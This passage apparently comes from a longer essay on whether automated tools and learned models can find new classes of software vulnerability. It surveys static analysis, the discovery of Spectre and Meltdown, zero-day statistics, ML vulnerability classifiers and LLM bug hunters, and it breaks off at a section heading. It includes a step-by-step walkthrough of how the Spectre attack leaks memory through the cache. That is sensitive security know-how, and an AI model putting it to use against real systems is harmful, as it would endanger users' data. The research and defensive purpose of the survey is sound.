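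Even a text search can find other instances of a simple mistake. A programmer commenting on Regehr's second post had found code that filled a whole object with zeros, which worked until somebody added a part that the zeros would damage. The programmer then searched for every similar command and fixed the rest.

A person who finds one defect can write a rule that catches others like it, but someone has to find the first one. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Can Static Analysis Tools Find More Defects?* (2023) summarises a study by Mehrpour and LaToza, who took problems that people had found in code review and rewrote them as rules. They concluded that static analysis might be able to detect as many as three quarters of all defects. Current tools detect far fewer, which suggests that what they lack is mostly rules. But the estimate is based on defects that reviewers had already noticed.

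Language models can now write some of these queries. QLCoder takes a known vulnerability and writes a CodeQL query meant to flag the vulnerable version of the program but not the fixed one. It succeeded for 94 of 176 vulnerabilities, including 30 of 65 from 2025 or later. This automates turning a known bug into a rule, but a person or a tool still has to find the original bug. Google's Big Sleep, a language-model system, has also used past bugs to look for variants.

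### Inferring rules from exceptions

An analyser can also work out some of a program's rules for itself. *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (Engler, Chen and colleagues, 2001) argued that the biggest obstacle to finding bugs was not knowing which rules to check. Hundreds or thousands of developers had worked on Linux and had written down almost none of its conventions. Engler and colleagues inferred the conventions from the code and looked for places that broke them.

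Two lines of code can be enough to reveal an error. One Linux driver checked whether a pointer called `card` was empty and, if it was, printed an error message that included a number stored at `card`. The check is useful only if `card` can be empty, but the driver can't safely read the number when it is. One of the two lines must be wrong, and the analyser can report the contradiction without determining which.

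Other conventions show up only as habits. When several tasks share a variable, programmers use a *lock* to stop two tasks from changing it at once, but C code doesn't usually state which lock protects which variable. Engler and colleagues' analyser starts by assuming that every lock protects every variable, then counts how often the code agrees. In their made-up example, the program uses variable `a` four times, three of them while holding the lock. It uses `b` three times, only once while holding the lock. The analyser scores each pairing with

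z = (e/n − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where n is the number of uses, e is the number that follow the supposed rule, and p₀ is the share expected to follow it, usually 0.9. For `a` the score is (0.75 − 0.9)/0.15 = −1, and for `b` it is about −3.3. The unprotected use of `a` therefore ranks higher as a likely bug. With 999 correct uses out of 1,000, the score would be about 10.4, and the single exception would be near the top of the list. A person reads down from the top and stops when there are too many false alarms.

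Engler and colleagues found hundreds of bugs in Linux and OpenBSD with six checkers of this general kind. The checkers recovered every rule the team had previously written by hand, plus ten to a hundred times as many others. Nobody had specified which lock protected which variable, and possibly nobody had ever written it down. This is the best counterexample to the idea that a static analyser can find only violations of rules people have given it.

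People still chose the form of the rules, which actions in the code count as evidence, and what counts as a contradiction. Each checker fills in the blanks of a template, such as "`<a>` must be paired with `<b>`" or "does lock `<L>` protect `<V>`?". A failure that fits none of the templates goes unreported, however unusual the code looks. But a template can be broad. One of them tests whether a particular security check always comes before a particular action. If BlueZ had checked for pairing in most of the places where it accepted a device, that template could have exposed the missing check without anyone writing a rule about Bluetooth.

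The method also assumes that most of the code is right. Engler and colleagues accepted this, remarking that if programmers were usually wrong, there would be much bigger things to worry about. But when a class of failure is new, most of the code is often wrong, because nobody has told programmers about the danger. If nearly every page on a website in 1998 pasted visitors' text straight into database commands, the method would have treated a page that avoided this as the exception.

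## Human researchers: where new vulnerability classes came from

In the cases so far, a person had to recognise the new class, whatever tool had found the first example. This raises the question of whether people do more than recombine what they know. Spectre and Meltdown are a good test, because few discoveries in computer security look more original. These two processor flaws became public in January 2018 and affected most of the world's computers.

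### How the two attacks read memory

Both attacks rely on the *cache*, a small, fast memory inside the processor that holds recently used data. A read takes about 5 ticks of the processor's clock from the fastest part of the cache and about 200 from main memory. A program can't list what the cache contains, but it can time its own reads, and a fast read means that something loaded that data recently. A *side channel* like this one leaks information through a by-product of a computation, such as its timing, rather than through its output.

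They also rely on *speculative execution*, the guessing ahead that played a part in Zenbleed. If a branch depends on a number still on its way from main memory, the processor saves its current state and continues along the path it predicts. If the prediction is wrong, it restores the saved state and discards the work. The program's results are the same either way, but the processor does not undo changes to the cache.

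Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*, show how to exploit this with two lines of harmless-looking code:

```
if (x < array1_size)
    y = array2[array1[x] * 256];
```

The first line checks that position `x` lies inside the list `array1`. Suppose the attacker can choose `x`, and a password sits in memory past the end of the list. The password begins with T, which computers store as the number 84.

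1. The attacker runs the code repeatedly with valid positions, so the processor starts to predict that the check will pass.
2. The attacker clears `array1_size` and `array2` from the cache, then supplies an `x` that points to the T.
3. While it waits for `array1_size`, the processor assumes the check will pass. It reads 84 and fetches item 84 × 256 = 21,504 of `array2`.
4. The check fails and the processor discards its work, but that part of `array2` stays in the cache.
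5. The attacker times a read of items 0, 256, 512 and so on. Only item 21,504 is fast, so the secret number was 84.

Multiplying by 256 spreads out the possible values so that each falls in a separate cache block. The attacker then adds one to `x` to get the next letter. A static analyser looking for a missing check would find nothing wrong, because the check is there.

In a second form of Spectre, the attacker trains the processor to mispredict where a program will jump next. The victim program then briefly runs a piece of its own code that the attacker chose.

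Meltdown is a simpler attack, in which an ordinary program tries to read forbidden memory belonging to the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. The affected Intel processors raised an error only after letting the next few instructions use the forbidden value, and those instructions could leave a trace of it in the cache. In *Meltdown*, Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018) read kernel memory this way at up to 503 kilobytes per second and recovered passwords saved in Firefox. Their attack failed on AMD and ARM processors, but Spectre worked on those too.

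### The ingredients and their dates

Almost every part of these attacks had already been published. The dates below come from the two papers and a 2018 retrospective published on the security blog cyber.wtf by Anders Fogh, a malware analyst who studied processors in the evenings.

| Year | Finding |
|---|---|
| 1967 | A method for running instructions out of order, which processors still use in developed form |
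| 1996 | The time a computation takes can reveal a secret key |
| About 2005 | Programs can steal keys by timing the cache |
| 2007 | Branch prediction can leak keys. Separately, attackers can build an attack from snippets of a program's own code |
| 2013 | Timing reveals where the kernel keeps its data, because the processor does much of a forbidden read before refusing it |
| 2014 | Flush+Reload, a precise way to time the cache |
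| 2016 | Programs can learn where other code sits in memory through the branch predictor they share |

Fogh and Gruss (2016), in *Using Undocumented CPU Behaviour to See into Kernel Mode and Break KASLR*, showed that instructions for loading data early also revealed the kernel's layout. Fogh later wrote that by the end of that year, researchers had explored the areas all around Meltdown, leaving it "a single blind spot on the map".

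The last steps to Meltdown and Spectre were short. Attacks from 2013 to 2016 had revealed where the kernel stored data, and Meltdown revealed the data itself. Horn (2018), a researcher on Google's zero-day team, Project Zero, describes the second form of Spectre as a reversal of earlier work, because he used the shared branch predictor to steer the victim's execution, while others had used it to learn about the victim's code.

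### Who found the flaws

Taipei Times (2018) reconstructed the story from interviews. At a conference in August 2016, Fogh and Daniel Gruss of Graz University of Technology discussed whether a program could read kernel memory. Gruss thought that chipmakers' testing would have caught such an obvious hole. Fogh raised the idea again in November with Gruss's colleague Michael Schwarz, who thought it would be too big a blunder for Intel to have made. Fogh connected the idea to speculative execution around the new year and pitched it to the Graz group in March 2017, but they were busy and still sceptical.

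Fogh continued alone and published a failed experiment in *Negative Result* (2017). The test used two instructions. The first read a forbidden kernel address, and the second read a location that depended on the result. Reading that location afterwards took about 71 clock ticks on average, compared with 286 when Fogh left out the second instruction. The processor had therefore run the second instruction even though the first was illegal. Fogh then used a kernel address that held the number 4,096, which should have shifted the second read by 4,096 bytes. The read didn't shift, so the processor had apparently supplied a zero instead of the real value.

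Fogh concluded that the attack didn't work, but warned that the experiment had opened a "Pandora's box", because discarded instructions left traces and kept running after a security violation. Horn later suggested that the zeros appear when the kernel data isn't sufficiently cached. If that is right, Fogh had the correct attack and only needed the data to be better cached.

Horn had already found Spectre and reported it to Intel, AMD and ARM on 1 June. That report did not include Meltdown. Horn's team had discussed reading kernel memory directly but thought it unlikely to work. They tested it later and reported it before Fogh published his post on 28 July.

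The Graz group came back to the idea because of interest in a patch called KAISER, which Gruss (2017) had posted to a Linux mailing list in May to stop programs from learning the kernel's layout. That autumn the group noticed engineers from Google, Amazon and Microsoft working hard to get the patch into Linux, without always saying why. Amazon still wanted one patch that made certain operations take about 400% longer in one of its tests. The group guessed that the companies knew of a much worse attack, and on 3 December they got Meltdown to work. Thomas Prescher of the German firm Cyberus had managed it in late November, after an evening with friends trying to understand Fogh's post.

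Another group, including Paul Kocher, Daniel Genkin and Yuval Yarom, found Spectre independently of Horn. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Kocher told Intel in December and learned that others had found it first.

These discoveries were not fully independent. Prescher worked from Fogh's post. Lipp and colleagues credit their conversations with Fogh for leading them to Meltdown, and say the activity around KAISER made them investigate. The Graz group had dismissed the idea for a year, but found the flaw quickly once they had reason to think it existed. Horn and Fogh are the clearest case of independent discovery, since neither knew of the other's work. But they had read some of the same papers, and Horn names the 2016 research on branch predictors as a starting point.

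*When Performance Is Pursued Above All* (Communications of the ACM, 2018) reports security expert Bruce Schneier's view that near-simultaneous discovery of bugs is not unusual. Fogh's explanation is that researchers all start from the same published work, so they see much the same limits to what is known. If so, anyone who knew the literature and was willing to run the test could have found the flaws.

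### Was it a recombination?

Kocher and colleagues describe their attacks as a combination of methods from three existing fields. That description, the dates and the overlapping discoveries are good evidence that Spectre and Meltdown were recombinations.

The usual explanation is that flaws such as Spectre broke a property nobody had been checking. Designers had assumed that mistakes in work the processor discarded could not affect security. When Horn reported the flaws, Intel answered that a vulnerable processor was not necessarily "working outside its intended functional specification". Microsoft had similarly seen nothing wrong with SQL injection. The fuzzer that found Zenbleed would have missed both Spectre and Downfall, because they leave the processor's final results correct. People had to write the missing requirement afterwards. Kocher and colleagues asked for processor manuals to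 state what information a chip may leak, and *SoK* (2021) surveys software defences against Spectre and the formal definitions of security they rely on.

Whether Spectre was a recombination depends on what counts as a known element, and each side can reject the other's definition. Calling it a recombination requires counting speculative execution, which was an ordinary processor feature in 2016. If only weaknesses and attacks that people had already named count, cache timing qualifies but speculative execution doesn't.

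The claim that nobody was checking the property holds only if the property is defined narrowly, as a rule that discarded work must leave no trace of secret data. The broader rule, that one program must not read another's memory, was decades old, and processors contained special circuits to enforce it. Even the narrow rule was not entirely new. Lipp and colleagues write that people had known for over 20 years that speed optimisations could undermine secure software, and that industry and researchers had accepted this in exchange for fast computers. Both flaws fit "new cause, known harm" better than "new harm", because anyone who saw a web page display the browser's saved passwords would have called it a failure without knowing anything about caches.

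Nobody could have found this leak by waiting for it to happen, because the secret comes out only if the attacker trains the predictor, clears the cache and times the reads. A test that planted a password and watched for it to leak would have detected nothing until someone had built nearly the whole attack. Automation helped a little at the start. In 2016 Fogh got frustrated with looking for leaks between programs by hand, wrote a tool to search for them, and made the link to speculative execution while preparing a talk about the tool.

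The Meltdown flaw was in nearly every Intel chip since 1995 and went unnoticed for about 22 years. Fogh attributes this to people looking where they expect to find something.

In the interview *A CPU Researcher Explains Why It Took 22 Years to Discover Fundamental Chip Flaw* (2018), Fogh recalls that around 2000 a researcher could find a hole in ordinary software just by searching for a certain kind of text operation. Processors were harder to inspect because their internals were hidden, and most rewards for finding bugs were only about $1,000. The specialists who studied processors trusted Intel's testing. Their writing up to 2016 contained all the ideas needed to find the flaw, but a model trained on it might also have learned their trust in Intel's testing.

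Once the class had a name, researchers quickly found new members. Kocher and colleagues had already listed ways to vary each half of the attack, such as misleading the processor about where a function returns, or timing a multiplication instead of the cache. In November 2018, Schneier on Security's *More Spectre/Meltdown-Like Attacks* reported that researchers had found seven more, after several others earlier that year. In *Fallout* (2019), Minkin, Moghimi and colleagues leaked data from the store buffer, a part of the processor that nobody had attacked in this way before.

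### What attackers actually use

Spectre is unusual, and most attacks don't require such an original discovery. Maddie Stone, then at Project Zero, studied the zero-days that defenders caught attackers using. Stone's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* counts 24, of which 6 were closely related to previously disclosed flaws. In 2022, the count was at least 9 of 18 for the first half of the year (Stone, 2022) and 17 of 41 for the whole year (Stone, 2023, *The ups and downs of 0-days*).

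To identify a variant, Stone worked out the mistake behind each attack and compared it with earlier bugs. Sometimes the match was almost exact. Two attacks on a Windows printing program differed mainly in the type of message they sent, number 0x75 in one and 0x6D in the other. In Internet Explorer, the same attacker exploited four versions of one mistake in about two years. One of Microsoft's patches for that mistake didn't stop the attack it was meant to stop.

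Tracing a Safari flaw took more work. Stone (2022) started from Apple's patch, which changed how the browser kept track of an object in memory. The code's history showed that developers had made the same change in 2013 to fix a bug, and that someone had undone it in 2016 while tidying the code. The 2013 test did not crash the newer browser, so Stone and a colleague had to find another way to trigger the bug before they could confirm that it was the same one.

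Other matches depend on judgement. The font library FreeType had two overflows in the same function, reported in 2014 and 2020, but different arithmetic errors caused them. Stone counts the second as a variant, though a stricter reader might call it a new instance of an old class. Stone also concedes that one of the earlier Chrome bugs on the list may not be truly related to the later one.

The remaining attacks were not necessarily new in kind. Stone writes that the vast majority of the zero-days detected in 2020 relied on memory corruption, a family that includes the buffer overflow. The 18 non-variants therefore represent at most 18 new classes, and probably far fewer.

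These figures cover only detected attacks, which Stone calls the "failure case" for an attacker. Defenders probably catch familiar attacks more easily because they know what to look for, which would make variants look more common than they are. An attack of an unknown class could run for years without being counted. Schneier said in 2018 that nobody knew whether intelligence agencies had already used Spectre or Meltdown. The counts also reflect what attackers need rather than what they could invent, since someone who can break in by changing one number has little reason to look for a new class.

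More recent counts show no surge of new zero-days. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Greig (2026), reporting for The Record on newer Google figures, writes that attackers exploited 141 of the vulnerabilities disclosed between January and August 2026, already more than the 127 for all of 2025. Google's researchers attribute the rise to faster use of high-risk flaws rather than to a surge in zero-days, and suggest that attackers may be using AI to study patches. They also report that AI is changing which types of vulnerability people discover, but that does not mean any of those types is new.

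### How often a new class appears

MITRE's list of weaknesses gives a rough idea of how often new classes appear. It gained a net 40 entries between December 2020 and October 2026, or about seven a year. By August 2026 people were disclosing more than 10,000 individual vulnerabilities a month, thousands of times the rate of new entries.

Seven a year could be too high or too low, because the list lags behind what specialists know. The number also depends on how finely one divides the classes, since Spectre, Meltdown, the seven attacks of November 2018 and Fallout could count as one class or as ten. A few new classes a year seems a reasonable guess.

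By this standard, most professional researchers will never discover a new class, and those who do will mostly build it from published parts. So a learned auditor that finds only variants and ordinary instances matches most people in the field, and we can't conclude from its record alone that training has limited it. A fairer test would be to give a model the processor research published by the end of 2016 and a chip to experiment on, withhold all later knowledge, and see whether it tries the experiment that the Graz group put off for a year.

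## Classifiers trained on known vulnerabilities

It is hard to remove every trace of a class of flaw from a large language model's training data, but experimenters can come closer with a small model. A vulnerability classifier, the simplest kind of learned auditor, takes a piece of code, usually a single function, and outputs the probability that it contains a vulnerability. The classifier can be run on every function in a program, so the search is trivial and the result depends almost entirely on the oracle, which is a score learned from past examples.

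### How a classifier learns from old fixes

The examples come from the records that software projects keep of their own changes. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *DIVERSEVUL*, collected 7,514 security fixes from 797 projects. If a fix changed a function, they labelled the old version vulnerable and the new version safe. They also labelled the unchanged functions in the same files safe. A fix for a bug like Heartbleed would produce a pair like this:

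```
old (vulnerable):  copy(reply, text, stated_length)

new (safe):        if (stated_length > received_length) return
                   copy(reply, text, stated_length)
```

The classifier usually starts as a neural network already trained on millions of pieces of ordinary code. It splits a function into short pieces of text, turns them into numbers, and computes an output between 0 and 1. If the output for the old version above is 0.3, the training program adjusts the network slightly to move the output towards 1. It does this many times for each of thousands of functions.

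The training labels don't explain why a function is vulnerable. The network may learn that a copy needs a length check, or anything else that tends to go with the label, such as long functions or one project's naming habits. The labels are also unreliable, because a security fix often changes harmless functions too. Chen and colleagues checked by hand 50 functions they had labeled vulnerable and found that 60% were labeled correctly.

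### Why a random split misleads

Researchers usually shuffle the labelled functions, train the classifier on most of them and test it on the rest. This puts functions from the same project, and often by the same programmer, in both the training and test sets. The classifier can then score well by recognising the coding style of projects that had many bugs.

Chen and colleagues kept some projects out of training and tested the model on them. Its F1 score, which combines the share of vulnerabilities a model finds with the share of its warnings that are correct, was 49% on projects it had trained on and 9.4% on the others. They were unsure of the cause, but suspected that the model had learned coding idioms specific to the training projects.

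Bad data makes the problem worse. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Li, Bui and colleagues (2025) examined seven public datasets and found that in one of them, BigVul, 94% of the supposed pairs had identical code before and after the fix. They then built a separate benchmark, BenchVul, with 50 vulnerable functions and 50 fixed ones for each of the 25 weaknesses that MITRE ranks as most dangerous. A model trained on BigVul classified 77.6% of BigVul's own test functions correctly but only 51.9% of BenchVul's, where guessing would get 50%. It flagged 91% of the vulnerable functions in BenchVul and, judging from its precision, about 87% of the fixed ones.

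The same model did much better after training on TitanVul, a dataset that Li and colleagues had cleaned with the help of language models. It scored 58.4% on TitanVul's own test functions and 76.7% on BenchVul, so some of the earlier failures came from poor data rather than from a limit on what a classifier can learn. But both tests used new instances of well-known vulnerability classes that the training data covered. Adding training examples generated by a language-model pipeline raised the BenchVul score to 87.4%, but the same pipeline had generated part of BenchVul, so the classifier may have learned the pipeline's style.

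### Telling a vulnerability from its fix

A stricter test gives the classifier both the vulnerable and the fixed version of the same function. The two share nearly all their code, so the classifier can't use a project's coding habits to tell them apart.

Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, tried this on six leading models of the time. After ordinary training, the models averaged 65.7% on a standard test made from FFmpeg and the emulator QEMU. When they replaced the safe functions in the test with fixed versions of the vulnerable ones, the average fell to 43.4%. A model that always gave both versions the same answer would have scored 50%. Training on pairs raised the average on pairs to 59.8% but lowered it on the standard test to 55.9%.

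The researchers also made changes to the code that should not affect the answer, such as adding a comment or reordering a function's parameters. Accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points on average. When they made the same kind of change to the training data, the models recovered about 69% of that loss. When they trained on one kind of change and tested on another, the models recovered none of it and did slightly worse than before. Learning to ignore one kind of change did not help the models ignore others.

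A later paper, *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens, 2026), also compared different kinds of unfamiliar code. The researchers collected 8,065 pairs involving memory and resource errors and trained CodeBERT, a fairly small model for code. They counted a pair as correct only if the model classified both versions correctly, so random guessing would get 25% of pairs right.

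| Test pairs | Both versions correct |
|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 39.5% |
| Known type of weakness, unfamiliar pattern of fix | 22.5% |
| Vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024, later than the training data | 19.8% |
| Projects absent from training | 18.9% |

The last three figures look worse than guessing mostly because the model often gave both versions the same answer, which is always right for one and wrong for the other. On unfamiliar projects, the model classified 51.7% of individual functions correctly and got both versions right in 18.9% of pairs. If it gave the same answer twice in a share s of pairs, then 18.9% + s/2 = 51.7%, so s is about 66%. It got both versions wrong in the remaining 15% or so. When it gave the two versions different answers, it was therefore right only slightly more often than wrong.

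The same calculation gives a better result for later vulnerabilities. The model classified 57.4% of those functions correctly, which means it gave both versions the same answer in about 75% of pairs and reversed only 5%. When its answers for the two versions differed, it was right about four times in five.

None of these tests excluded a whole class of weakness from training, so even the unfamiliar patterns belonged to types the model had trained on. Ievtushenko and colleagues grouped the patterns by the characters in the changed lines, which is only a rough guide to how the bugs worked. A classifier that performs this poorly on new instances of known classes is unlikely to recognise new classes reliably.

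Larger models have also performed poorly. Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, tested eight language models and 15 variants with extra vulnerability training on 417 pairs of vulnerable and patched code from the Linux kernel. The best detection score was 52.1%, where 50% is chance. Some models labeled almost everything vulnerable and others almost nothing, both on older code and on vulnerabilities from 2025. Extra training changed how often a model flagged code as vulnerable but hardly improved its ability to distinguish the vulnerable version from the patched one.

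One of Zibaeirad and Vieira's examples shows that a vulnerability may be hard to see from a single function. A kernel function set a flag to "true", which looked harmless. But another file defined the flag as a yes-or-no value, when the kernel needed to count how many users shared an object. Without the count, the kernel could use memory after releasing it. The two researchers included such definitions in their samples, so missing context does not fully explain the low scores.

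These experiments used fairly small models and mostly had them classify code immediately. Much larger general-purpose models, which can explore a program and test suspected bugs, have found serious bugs in real software.

### Leaving out types of weakness

Nie, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VulnLLM-R*, came closer to a held-out class test. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general seven-billion-parameter language model, to reason about a function before giving a verdict. Two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, wrote the examples of reasoning, and the researchers kept only those that reached the correct answer. Where both larger models kept failing, the researchers gave them written advice about that type of weakness and had them try again.

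The test included 6 types of weakness in Python and 14 in C and C++ that were absent from this training. For comparison, Nie and colleagues trained one version on the larger models' unfiltered reasoning and another to answer without reasoning. The table gives F1 scores, and "all types" includes the unseen ones.

| Version | Python, all types | Python, unseen | C, all types | C, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
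| Filtered reasoning | 0.723 | 0.719 | 0.737 | 0.776 |
| Unfiltered reasoning | 0.675 | 0.580 | 0.570 | 0.359 |
| No reasoning | 0.797 | 0.497 | 0.784 | 0.683 |

The version without reasoning had the highest overall scores, but its scores dropped sharply on unseen types of weakness. On those types, the filtered reasoning version's score fell by only 0.004 in Python and rose in C. A developer who looked only at overall scores would have chosen the version that was worse on unseen types.

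Nie and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps a model transfer what it has learned to new types of vulnerability. That is plausible, since someone who can follow a value through a program can notice many different mistakes. But reasoning alone was not enough, because the unfiltered version (the middle row) also reasoned and did worse on unseen types in C than the version that didn't. The quality of the reasoning examples seems to matter a great deal. The Python result also rests on few cases, since the whole test had only 142 functions.

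The larger doubt is whether the unseen types were new to the model. They were missing from the vulnerability training, but Qwen had already trained on a huge amount of text, which must have included a good deal about common weaknesses. The test is evidence of this, because the model had to give the weakness's number on MITRE's list. The numbers are arbitrary, so nobody could work out from a piece of code that SQL injection is number 89 without having seen the number somewhere. The larger models that wrote the reasoning examples presumably knew the list too, and may have mentioned other types while ruling them out.

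Nie and colleagues reply that the original Qwen model did poorly on the task, so the ability must have come from their training. But a model can score poorly because it can't yet apply knowledge it already has. A student who has read about every disease may still diagnose badly, and practice on ten diseases could improve the student's diagnosis of an eleventh. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of practice carries over, but it doesn't show what would happen with a weakness that was absent from the original model's training data.

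Two vulnerability types can also be closely related. In a separate test on whole projects, Nie and colleagues merged reading past the end of a buffer with writing past it, and using memory after release with releasing it twice. If a model has trained on one member of such a pair, the other is hardly a new kind of failure.

The good scores did not carry over to another benchmark either. *VULPO* (Li, Yu et al., 2025) tested VulnLLM-R on pairs of vulnerable and fixed C and C++ functions, along with code from elsewhere in the project. The model had to identify the specific vulnerability in the old version and recognise that the new version no longer had it. VulnLLM-R succeeded on 5.08% of pairs, while Qwen3-4B, a smaller model without vulnerability training, succeeded on 7.45%. In about 90% of pairs, VulnLLM-R missed the vulnerability in the old version and correctly reported nothing in the new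 one. The task was harder than naming a vulnerability type, and the comparison comes from a team promoting a rival model, which scored 22.60%.

Li, Yu and colleagues also examined 5,527 answers in which DeepSeek-R1 had correctly called a function vulnerable, and found that 65.5% named the wrong type of vulnerability. Some of these errors were harmless, since MITRE's categories overlap and 7.5% of the mislabelled answers still explained the real cause. But *VulReaD* (2026) reports that language models tend to label rare weaknesses as common or neighbouring ones. In one example, a model mistook a memory leak for an attempt to release an invalid pointer.

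The first example of a new class would probably be mislabeled too, because a model that must choose a number from MITRE's list cannot answer that the list is missing an entry. It could correctly detect a vulnerability but file it under an old name, much as the Wisconsin researchers filed the C shell crash under "interaction effects".

### What theory says about unfamiliar cases

Instead of trying to recognise every vulnerability, a detector could flag any code that looks unlike its training data and leave the rest to a person. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2021), Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath proved that no such detector can be sure of beating chance unless someone makes assumptions about the new cases. The argument needs three premises:

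1. The detector learns only from familiar cases.
2. It may flag only a small share of familiar cases, say 5%, because otherwise people would ignore it.
3. The new cases could look like anything.

Any detector flags some inputs and lets the rest through. By the second premise, it lets through 95% of familiar cases. By the third premise, the new cases could all be among the inputs it lets through. The detector would then catch none of them, while flagging 5% of inputs at random would catch 5%. One can build such a set of new cases for any detector, so no detector is guaranteed to work on every possible set.

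A vulnerability can belong to a new class even when the code looks familiar. The two lines of code that Spectre exploited contained a proper check, and a detector trained on good code in 2016 would have had no basis for flagging them.

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues required only that a detector get closer to the best possible one as its training data grows. They proved that even this is impossible in several general settings, including ones where familiar and new cases overlap. They also found conditions that make it possible, but these restrict which cases can arise or which detectors are available.

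These theorems rule out a guarantee, but a detector may still do well on the new cases that occur in practice. The third premise is the most open to challenge, because real failures don't take every possible form. AddressSanitizer, for example, assumes that a failure will touch memory the program doesn't own.

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues changed the task instead, in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020). Their classifier may abstain, and it sees all the test inputs, without labels, before it answers. The method works as follows:

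1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Look for a second classifier of the same kind that agrees with the first on the training data but disagrees with it as often as possible on the test inputs.
3. Abstain wherever the two disagree.
4. Repeat until no rival classifier disagrees on more than a few of the remaining inputs.

Suppose a simple classifier judges a function only by the longest input it accepts. In the training data, every function that accepts at most 100 bytes is safe, and every function that accepts more than 200 is vulnerable. A test function accepts up to 150 bytes. A cut-off at 120 would label it vulnerable, and a cut-off at 180 would label it safe. Both cut-offs fit the training data, so the classifier abstains.

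Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the classifier will make few errors on the test inputs it answers and will rarely abstain on inputs like those in training. With n training examples and n test inputs, both rates shrink in proportion to √(d/n), ignoring a logarithmic factor, where d measures how flexible the family of classifiers is. This holds even if an attacker chooses the test inputs.

The result is consistent with the theorems, because they allow the classifier to abstain on every unfamiliar case. The proof also assumes that one rule in the family under consideration correctly labels both the training data and the test inputs. That assumption fails if people labelled the data before they understood the danger. For example, a dataset from 1995 might contain many functions that pass untrusted input to printf as the format string, all labelled safe. Every classifier that fits those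 labels will label the next such function safe too. Because these classifiers all agree, the method doesn't abstain, and it misses the format-string bug.

Abstaining helps somewhat in practice. Ievtushenko and colleagues measured how far each test function lay from its nearest neighbour in the training data, using CodeBERT's internal representation of code. The classifier was 71.6% accurate on the nearest 30% of functions and 53.4% accurate on the furthest 40%. A model's own confidence was a less reliable warning of errors. They also trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder, and found that its accuracy fell from 68.0% on the most familiar code to 53.9% on the least familiar, while its average confidence fell only from about 81% to 78%.

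Distance from the training data is an imperfect guide to where the classifier will make mistakes. The vulnerabilities from 2024 were furthest from the training data, but the classifier made more mistakes on unfamiliar projects. Someone warned that a function is unfamiliar also still has to check whether anything is wrong with it.

### Learned intrusion detection

Network defenders faced this problem earlier. Intrusion detection systems monitor network traffic for attacks. Many researchers hoped to train them on normal traffic alone and have them flag everything else, which in principle would catch attacks that nobody had described.

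In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson explained why systems that detect attacks by flagging unusual network traffic were rarely used in practice, despite a great deal of research. They argued that machine learning is much better at finding things similar to what it has seen than at finding things that are different. A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but a system trained only on normal traffic has no examples of attacks, so it has to treat anything unusual as suspicious. Network traffic varies enormously, and most unusual traffic is harmless.

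Attacks are also rare, so even a low error rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. If a network handles a million connections a day and ten are attacks, a system that wrongly flags one harmless connection in a thousand will raise about 1,000 false alarms a day. Vulnerability classifiers have the same problem. The best one that Chen and colleagues trained wrongly flagged 3.5% of safe functions.

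Sommer and Paxson also pointed to what they called a semantic gap. An alarm may correctly flag traffic as unusual without indicating whether it is an attack or a new piece of office software, so a person still has to determine which it is.

Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues later ran a held-out class test on network attacks, in *From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection* (2023). They removed one type of attack from the training data, trained a classifier on the others, and measured how much of the missing type it caught. The classifiers detected most of the missing types fairly well, but did badly on a few. Those few tended to differ most from the attacks left in training on measurements such as the size and timing of the traffic. Because the classifiers had trained only on tables of traffic data, removing a type from those tables made it entirely new to them. They could still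 catch it, provided that it resembled the old attacks in the features someone had chosen to record.

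## Language models searching real software for bugs

The classifiers in the last section mostly looked at a single function and labeled it once. A large language model can also open other files, run the program, and try again when a guess is wrong. Systems built this way have found thousands of bugs in widely used software, and most of those made public so far are labeled as familiar types of bug.

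### From Big Sleep to Mythos Preview

In November 2024, Google announced that Big Sleep had found an exploitable memory bug in SQLite, a database engine built into most phones and browsers. Big Sleep is a language-model system from Google's Project Zero and its AI laboratory DeepMind. Its developers used the model instead of a query to do variant analysis, giving it recent changes to SQLite and asking it to look for similar problems that those changes had not fixed.

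SQLite used the column number −1 to mean a row's own identifier. One function didn't handle this case and used the number to calculate a position in a list, so it wrote to memory just before the list. Google's team then ran the fuzzer AFL for 150 CPU-hours without finding the bug. SQLite's developers fixed it the day they heard of it, before it reached an official release.

By April 2026 Anthropic was running searches that needed no earlier bug as a starting point. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe the procedure:

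1. Claude rates every file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that reads raw data from the internet might get a 5.
2. Starting with the highest ratings, a separate copy of the model takes each file. Its prompt amounts to a request to find a security vulnerability.
3. The copy reads the code and forms a hypothesis about what could go wrong.
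4. It runs the program to test the hypothesis, adding debugging code if it needs to, and repeats this as often as necessary.
5. It reports either that it found no bug, or a bug with an input that triggers it.
6. Another copy reads the report and judges whether the bug is real and interesting.

This procedure runs the program far less often than a fuzzer, which runs it millions of times and gets a little information from each run. The model chooses each run to test a particular idea.

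Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the candidate flaws that Mythos Preview and its other models find in open-source software, which stood at 37,966 on 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, which had fixed 629 of them. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the confirmed findings include bugs the maintainers don't intend to fix and duplicates, so not all of them are new. The count excludes flaws that companies find in their own code. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 organisations with early access to Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June.

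### A 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD

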